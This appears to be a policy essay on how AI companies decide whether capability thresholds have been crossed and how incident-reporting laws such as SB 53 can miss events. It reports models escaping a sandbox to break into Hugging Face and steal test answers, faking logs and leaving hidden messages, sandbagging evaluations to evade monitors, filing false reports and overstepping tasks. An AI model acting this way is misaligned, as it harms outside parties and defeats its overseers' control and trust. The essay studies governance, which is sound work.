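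Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible and that the best current practice reached the first. The embedded programs may have passed the first level, since they involve deeper access and rely less on the company's own statements, as the second level requires. Nobody has yet shown that an evaluator working under these arrangements would catch a developer that tried to mislead it.

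Funding is another weakness. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each in the field over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government money. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a plan for government support ready by December 15, 2026, that covers who pays such evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent.

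## What happens when a company decides whether its own trigger has fired?

Outside evaluators can comment on a test result, but the company still decides whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, and deciding that it has can be very expensive. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), leaves a lot to judgment. Staff run automated tests with pass marks chosen beforehand, and a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The group weighs all the evidence, so a score above the pass mark does not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold. It then advises the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the decision and may do so without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse that decision.

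Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its model has the dangerous ability. Declaring that the trigger has fired costs C, the price of the required response. Wrongly declaring that it hasn't costs L, which covers fines, lost customers and any other harm to the company. A company that considered only its own costs would declare that the trigger had fired when p was greater than C/L. If L is $10 billion (an invented figure), the company would accept a $200 million response when p is above 2%, but a $4 billion response only when p is above 40%. If C is greater than L, the company would say the trigger hadn't fired even if it were certain that the model had the ability. C can be greater than L because L leaves out the harm to other people, which is most of the harm from a catastrophe.

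A safety framework is supposed to keep this standard fixed, however burdensome the response. Decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the standard shifts anyway, although both companies also accepted some findings that had burdensome consequences.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the framework's two capability thresholds. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

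OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached its threshold for hacking ability because it could not rule this out. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence. The model was the first to reach the pass marks on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. On the most realistic test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But it solved none of a set of multi-stage scenarios from Irregular, an outside security firm.

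The finding required safeguards against misuse, which OpenAI had spent months preparing. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a way to bypass them with a single message. Given up to 200 tries per request, the method succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it could still use monitoring to catch and ban people who got past the safeguards. OpenAI therefore decided both whether the trigger had fired and whether its own response was good enough.

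The dispute concerned a different safeguard, protection against misalignment, which the framework also lists for models rated High in cybersecurity before their large-scale use inside the company. This protection is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put it in place. If so, OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

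OpenAI answered that the safeguard applies only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and that its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

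The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's table, but in the column that describes the risk. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, since one would expect a safeguard to address the risk beside it, but an appendix to the framework counts against that reading. The appendix lists arguments OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model, including that the model cannot act autonomously. Under the appendix, OpenAI could meet the requirement by showing that the model lacks autonomy, but it would need test results to do so.

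OpenAI conceded in the system card that it lacked robust evaluations of long-range autonomy. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterward, would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. OpenAI would have struggled if it had to prove that the model lacked autonomy, but it had no obligation if the requirement applied only once someone had shown autonomy.

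OpenAI therefore resolved two uncertainties about the same model in opposite directions. It treated High hacking ability as present because it could not rule it out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent even though it could not measure that well either. The safeguards required for hacking were ready, while OpenAI was still developing those that autonomy would have required. The decisions may have other explanations, since OpenAI considered misuse the more immediate danger and its monitoring suggested that the model was unlikely to misbehave. But a company that required more evidence before a more burdensome response would have made the same two decisions.

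California's attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI could have amended its framework before the release, as the law allows. Instead, it explained in the system card what it had meant.

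### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, and reportedly operated for days without human direction (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, 2026).

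The intrusion raised the question of whether either model had reached the framework's higher threshold, "Critical". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

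Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to have met the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they had not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston also thought OpenAI could argue that the definition was not met, because the flaws the models exploited may not have included the most severe kind. But the phrase "of all severity levels" appears only in the first condition. Under the second, the argument would be about whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the attack strategy was "novel", and the framework gives no test for either.

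OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold. It replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, with oversight from a board committee, and would publish a technical report. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On September 1 it declared a model Critical for the first time. That model was Astra, which had not taken part in the intrusion. The unreleased model that did take part had therefore not been designated Critical by then.

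Underestimating a model can remove protections well before anyone formally applies a threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. As part of the testing procedure, the model also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the intrusion. That strengthens the case for protecting internal use as well, which was the subject of the February dispute. Johnston then asked where the misalignment safeguards were, since a model that had worked alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy.

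### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 6, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company had also begun monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

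OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and this monitoring used about 20% more compute.

These were burdensome steps to take on an unproven finding, and good evidence that a company will not always decide that a dangerous ability is absent. But they fell short of the full halt that a Critical finding requires. In February, "cannot rule out" had been enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High and apply that level's misuse safeguards. In August, with the same degree of doubt about Critical, OpenAI paused only part of the work and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls.

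The order of events also made it easier for OpenAI to conclude that its trigger had fired, because that conclusion no longer meant stopping the main work. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company restarted the large training run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The same announcement, dated September 1, declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

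OpenAI can fairly answer that the rule worked as intended, since the halt was only meant to last until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and it had spent weeks strengthening them. The weakness is that OpenAI can end the halt without any outsider's agreement, because it writes the standard for Critical safeguards and decides when a model meets it.

The framework had also promised an update before any model reached Critical. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and would involve outside organizations, but on September 1 it judged Astra by the April 2025 definition. In July, according to The Next Web, it had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the framework, a step it described as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing.

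By September the evidence about Astra was strong. The model scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In expert-led assessments, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. When p is close to 1, a company has little reason to deny that its trigger has fired unless responding would harm it more than being wrong. The burden of responding can most easily change the decision when the evidence is uncertain.

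OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to organizations in an access program called Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could initially use its most advanced hacking abilities. Other users got a version with stronger refusals and with monitors that can pause or stop a task. OpenAI warned that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving prohibited help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving the monitors to catch the other 8.5%.

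OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI noted that this evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence that the model is below a threshold. More decisions then depend on the company's judgment, which can be influenced more by how burdensome the response would be.

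### Anthropic's retreat from the pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model needed them.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger security for model weights. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had no proof that a model had crossed the threshold. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, so under a rule that required proof, the safeguards would still have been off.

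Anthropic also narrowed the required response in the month it was due. On May 14, 2025, it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model's weights. The footnote had previously excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) describes the change on its policy page as a minor revision. There was a practical argument for it, since securing the weights against these employees would probably have taken much longer than the company had.

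Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2024, when Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It also disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts. Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic reported them, but the company was free to loosen the deadline it had missed.

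The next threshold Anthropic's models approached was AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main misalignment risks and explaining how it had dealt with them. On February 10, 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which did part of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

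Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a single, higher threshold replaced it, which a model reaches when it can compress two years of AI progress into one year. The new version also dropped the commitment to write an affirmative case.

Version 3.0 also dropped the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic gave two reasons: a company that paused alone might let less careful rivals take the lead, and the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would have been so burdensome.

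The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. The next level was widely understood to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. The employee thought Anthropic could not do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. Still, the employee did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

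This is the most direct evidence available that the more demanding the response, the stronger the pressure on a company's decision about whether its trigger has fired. It comes from someone who was arguing for the change and had a reason to emphasize the old policy's faults, but few employees would invent a pressure that casts doubt on their own company's safety assessments. The pressure could have had an effect even if, as the statement says, no call was unreasonable. When the evidence is unclear, reasonable people can decide either way, so a company could resolve every close case in its own favor without making an unreasonable call.

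The same employee credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and the employee doubted that it would have happened without a public commitment. Much of ASL-3 was demanding but within reach, while the requirements for the next level were out of reach. Staff responded to those by improving security gradually and hoping that models would not reach the threshold soon. A demanding response can therefore motivate a company to prepare, as long as the company believes it can be ready in time.

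Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and honored it, it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the commitment but used an existing escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. But that would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own model added little to the existing danger, so the pressure would only have shifted to that judgment. They concluded that admitting the constraint was better than keeping a promise that Anthropic would not carry out.

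In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it is continuing. Because an unfavorable conclusion no longer forces the company to stop, it has less reason to avoid reaching one. Anthropic also committed to keeping the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

Williams and Freund point out a drawback of the change. A pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and might have prompted others to act. If a company instead reported that the risk was unacceptable but defended going ahead, it would not get the same reaction. Danger could then rise from one report to the next without any single event alarming the public or a regulator.

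The reports also rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. Version 3.0 required independent review only for extremely capable models, and only if the company had heavily redacted a report. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The same month, it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers that appropriate, so pausing, which the old policy tied to a finding, is now left to the company's discretion.

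## How can a serious event fall outside an incident-reporting rule?

The legal definition of a reportable event can include conditions that are just as hard to judge as a capability, even though an attack or a death has either happened or not. A rule that responds to events may therefore leave a company as much room for judgment as a capability threshold does. In 2026, California officials concluded that the best-known AI attack of the year did not meet the state's definition.

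### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, in AGORA's text, any of four things is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

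A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will, in a single incident, contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

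The first three categories require actual harm. If a thief copies the weights of a leading model but hasn't yet hurt anyone, the developer doesn't have to report the theft, although a warning would be most useful at that point. SB 53's whistleblower section defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly. In FindLaw's text of that section, stealing weights also counts if it leads only to property damage. An employee could therefore be right to call a theft a critical safety incident even though the employer has no duty to report it.

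### Did the Hugging Face intrusion qualify?

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked in July whether the three state laws that share this definition required OpenAI to report that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth category could apply. That category applies only if every element of it is present.

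The first element is deception. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deceiving the developer. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that nobody outside the company yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. Stronger evidence of deception came in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports METR's finding that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log that a developer uses for monitoring is close to the ordinary meaning of deception.

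The second element concerns the test. The statute excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit the behavior in question, which here is deceiving the developer. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure their hacking ability, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exclusion more broadly, as covering tests of this kind. Arnold and Llerena say the test was meant to bring out hacking in a closed environment and that, as far as they knew, its designers had not contemplated an attack on a real company.

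They consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion came nowhere near causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious. But the definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and the models had done both. An event can show that mass harm has become more likely without causing any. The statute doesn't explain how large an increase is "material", so a company's lawyers could defend either answer.

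California officials decided that the event was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR's findings about the faked logs came out. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The state's attorney general has opened a separate investigation into the hack.

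The rule missed this event without any manipulation, because its definition was too narrow. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion itself, spoke to law enforcement and gave outside investigators limited access. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a company must establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, when a report is meant to help others find out whether those are present.

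### The European duty

The EU's definition of a serious incident has no 50-person minimum and doesn't mention deception. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that it still depends mostly on harm. Only one of its four categories, infringement of EU laws meant to protect fundamental rights, is a partial exception. Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers can apply this category, because someone would first have to list the relevant obligations and work out how a breach of each would show up in a developer's data.

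OpenAI notified EU authorities of the intrusion, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It is less clear that the company had to. The intrusion harmed nobody's health, and whether it infringed fundamental rights might depend on whether it exposed personal data. A vague definition may lead cautious companies to report more, because they can't be sure they are exempt, but it also makes it easier for less cautious companies to decide they are exempt. GovAI adds that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

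### How a company could avoid a report

A company that wanted to avoid reporting could do so in several ways. Nobody has shown that a developer has used any of them to escape SB 53.

The simplest way is for the developer not to look for it. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a company that doesn't review its internal agents' logs will discover very little. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had previously gone unnoticed or undisclosed. Those firms may not have been avoiding discovery, but the speed of the findings suggests that finding the incidents only required looking for them.

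Outsiders also cannot easily establish when a company discovered something. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, weeks before the intrusion. But the outside investigators could study only the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the problem.

A company that has noticed an event could delay the finding that starts the reporting period. It might say it has not yet discovered a *critical safety incident* because it is still working out whether the model was deceptive and the risk had increased. The reasonable-belief wording in New York and Illinois makes this harder.

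Under a discovery rule, the reporting clock starts when a company detects an event, so even an honest company can report long after it happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but a discovery rule with a 15-day deadline would have allowed it.

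A company could also describe the event as part of a test. The exclusion in the fourth category depends on what an evaluation was designed to elicit, and the company writes the design. If a test plan lists every form of misbehavior as something to study, the company will have to report almost nothing that happens during the test. A regulator could limit this by requiring a dated plan and excluding only behavior that is listed in the plan and stays inside the test environment.

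A developer can split a serious event into smaller incidents because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident. Suppose one flaw leads a model to do $300 million of damage at each of four companies. The $1.2 billion total is over the statutory amount, but if the developer treats the damage at each company as a separate incident, each is far below it. Gomez and colleagues note that SB 53 has no rule for adding related events together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

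Finally, a company could have its lawyers run the inquiry, so that legal privilege protects their exchanges with the investigators. Privilege generally covers communications but not the underlying facts, so it doesn't remove a duty to report. But it can keep the analysis away from regulators, and lawyers may advise staff to write less down or to stop before they reach a conclusion. Companies also have ordinary reasons for caution. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is for preventing the next incident.

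### Crash reports for driver-assistance systems

A crash-reporting rule that counted only driver-assistance systems active at the moment of impact could miss serious crashes. These systems steer, brake and accelerate while a person supervises, and they may switch off, or the driver may take over, just before a crash. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact. A manufacturer could exploit such a rule by making the system switch off when a crash became unavoidable.

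NHTSA's standing order of June 2021 requires reports of certain kinds of crashes if a vehicle's driving-automation system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. Nobody has to show that the system caused the crash. The agency accepts reports of some crashes that had nothing to do with the system so that it can investigate the others.

The order also starts the reporting period early. A company has notice of a crash once it receives an allegation of one, such as from a news report, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. It therefore can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion about what happened. The same wording in an AI law would have started the reporting period when someone first alleged that a model had broken into a system.

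An amendment that took effect in June 2025 kept the 30-second window but relaxed other parts of the order. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash that would have qualified only because a vehicle needed towing.

A good definition has not guaranteed prompt reports. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after receiving numerous reports of crashes that were at least several months old. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA could spot the delay by comparing crash dates with report dates, and SB 53 also requires reports to include the date of the incident. But incidents that are never reported may be harder to find in AI. A crash usually leaves damaged cars and witnesses, and often a police record, so others can find out about it even if the manufacturer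 never reports it. If a model misbehaves inside a developer's own network, the only evidence may be logs that the developer controls.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether written criteria pick out the incidents they should. They drew up eight criteria, including whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether the event was a near miss. Three kinds of event, including loss of developer control, call for escalation even before any harm occurs. They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, chosen to cover different kinds of risk. For each incident, they asked whether it would have triggered a response, at which step and on what evidence, and they varied the details to see when the answer changed.

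| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: needs international coordination (5) | State-backed hacking with Anthropic's Claude; sexualized deepfakes made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert: share information or offer support (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
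| Discard: no international response (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Seven of the ten incidents produced some response, but that is not a detection rate, because the researchers chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and made the judgments themselves. They also tested their own framework rather than SB 53 or the AI Act. The framework discarded some incidents deliberately, since it follows existing legal exclusions for military uses.

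Four of the five escalations depended on grouping related events. A single deepfake might rate only 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, but at its peak Grok was producing about 6,700 an hour. Even after grouping, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm rose above level 3 in any category of harm, and the criteria require level 4. Someone applying the criteria strictly might therefore have missed both, although the researchers count them as caught.

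Chatbot harm is a further problem because it has no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If those risk factors alone required a report, the trigger would always be active. Gomez and colleagues would instead require a report when the rate rises abnormally above a baseline, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Regulators would first need common definitions and continuous data. Without them, each developer would in effect set its own baseline.

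### A lower bar and a lighter report

SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty this light should apply to many more events, and that legislators should save the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They would base reporting on whether an event could change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. If a full report would interfere with handling an incident, a brief notice could come first.

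That test is also weak because a company could decide that its own incident taught nobody anything. A test based on what the model did would be harder to dispute. Hoefer describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026, which comes closer to such a test. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.

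The Hugging Face intrusion would probably meet that definition. In another episode, an Anthropic model was told to fill in a practice form that failed to load, and it filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. That might meet the definition too. The guidance also covers near misses, and GovAI would make reporting them mandatory. A company could still dispute whether an action was "significant", but it wouldn't have to decide whether the model had been deceptive.

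A looser definition also brings in more reports that don't matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten serious events happen in a year. A strict definition produces 20 reports, four of them about serious events, and officials study them all. A loose definition produces 1,000 reports covering all ten events, but officials have time to study only 100. If they choose at random, they will find one serious event on average, compared with four under the strict definition. The loose definition does better only if a quick first look gives each serious report more than a 40% chance of further study.

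AI incidents are far fewer than the millions of cash reports that American banks file, most of which investigators never open. California's governor's office counts "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, few enough for a small team to read a report on each. If every blocked attempt became a reportable near miss, officials would have more to read, developers would spend more time on reports, and the state would hold more sensitive detail about how safeguards fail. A short first notice, with a fuller report only when officials ask for one, would limit these problems.

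### Reports on a schedule

Periodic reports are due whether or not anything has happened, which avoids arguments about when an event starts the reporting deadline. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that periodic reports also reduce the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. But periodic reports arrive too late for emergencies, so they can only supplement urgent notices.

SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law doesn't set minimum standards for the assessment, a company has a reason to do it less thoroughly or skip it. A required list of contents, including the number of control failures and how the company looked for them, would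 partly address this problem.

### Protecting reporters, and the companies that report

Employees are the best check on a company that avoids investigating or keeps its findings with its lawyers. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices strange network traffic but has no safety role may not fit that definition. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection. Extending the definition to anyone who works with the models would add little burden, though it would probably lead to some mistaken complaints.

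The company itself may also need some protection to report candidly. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, but the attorney general, who can seek penalties, may handle them. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors, which shield a company from some consequences of what it reports.

International aviation rules similarly require investigation of near misses without assigning blame. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines, across nine safety-critical industries, whether a regulator or an agency without regulatory powers should run the reporting system. American pilots, for example, can send safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes identifying details.

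Separating reports from punishment is harder in AI because a few companies produce most of the serious incidents, so a report without names may still identify its source. A broad safe harbor could let a careless company escape penalties by reporting quickly. A narrower one would stop the state from using a prompt and truthful report as evidence against the company. Regulators and victims could still act on evidence from elsewhere. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion itself and could still have relied on its own records.

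### Proposals to amend SB 53

A reporting rule can easily miss a serious event if its definition of an incident is written around an earlier one. On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, but probably not the false police tip or the visa applications, which involved no stolen secrets.

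The request came in the final days of the legislative session, and SB 53's definition remains unchanged. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). At an oversight hearing on October 27, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee promised a comprehensive package of bills for the next session (Leathley (2026), *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The state's November 18 recommendations include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and the power to order a dangerous model shut down (Governor of California (2026), *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

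Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on those recommendations, and that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could prepare for them. The new Legislature takes office on December 7. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that a special session would let the bills take effect immediately, but that the decision to call one would more likely fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting" but has not yet said which events it would cover.

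## Can rivals and outsiders make a trigger fire, or keep it from firing?

Outsiders can also have a reason to game a rule that binds a company. They can cause the event that triggers the rule, report that event, spoil the measurement, or influence where lawmakers set the threshold.

| Actor | Possible motive | Likely means | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | A bet on whether the trigger fires | Pay a company to cause or avoid the event | Done in credit markets in 2017 and 2018 |
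| Attacker | Leverage over a victim | Report the victim to a regulator | Done under US securities rules in 2023 |
| Competitor | A rival's delay or higher costs | Provoked incidents, complaints, leaked tests, lobbying | Lobbying is documented, though its motives are disputed |
| Government | An advantage for its own firms | Exempt them, or use an override against foreign ones | A possibility under existing laws |

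### A default arranged for profit

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer makes regular payments to the seller, who must pay out if the company suffers a "credit event", such as failing to pay $1 million or more when it is due. The buyer doesn't have to own any of the debt, so a swap can also be a plain bet that the company will default.

In *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P. et al* (2018), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York describes how one investor arranged to win such a bet. GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, bought swaps on Hovnanian, an American homebuilder struggling to refinance its debt. Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Said to Slash Its Position in Controversial CDS Trade* (2018) puts GSO's position at $333 million. GSO then offered Hovnanian below-market financing on the condition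 that the company default.

Hovnanian agreed to have a subsidiary buy $26 million of its bonds, and then to skip the interest it owed that subsidiary on May 1, 2018. Half a year's interest at 8% came to $1.04 million, $40,000 above the $1 million trigger. Hovnanian had the money to pay, and the other bondholders would still get their interest. The default was too small to let its other lenders demand early repayment.

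A default alone would have earned GSO little, because the seller of a swap pays the difference between the debt's face value and the market price of the company's cheapest bond, and Hovnanian's bonds were trading near face value. So the deal included a new bond that would trade far lower because it paid only 5% and ran until 2040. Solus, a hedge fund that had sold $260.5 million of the swaps, cited analysts' guesses in its *Complaint* that the new bond would fetch at most 50 cents on the dollar. At that price, $333 million of swaps would pay out about $167 million.

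Solus had tried to keep the trigger from firing by offering Hovnanian cheap financing of its own. Under the terms, Hovnanian would be in default on its loans from Solus if a missed payment triggered the swaps. Hovnanian had no swaps, but both sides were willing to pay for its decision, and GSO offered more.

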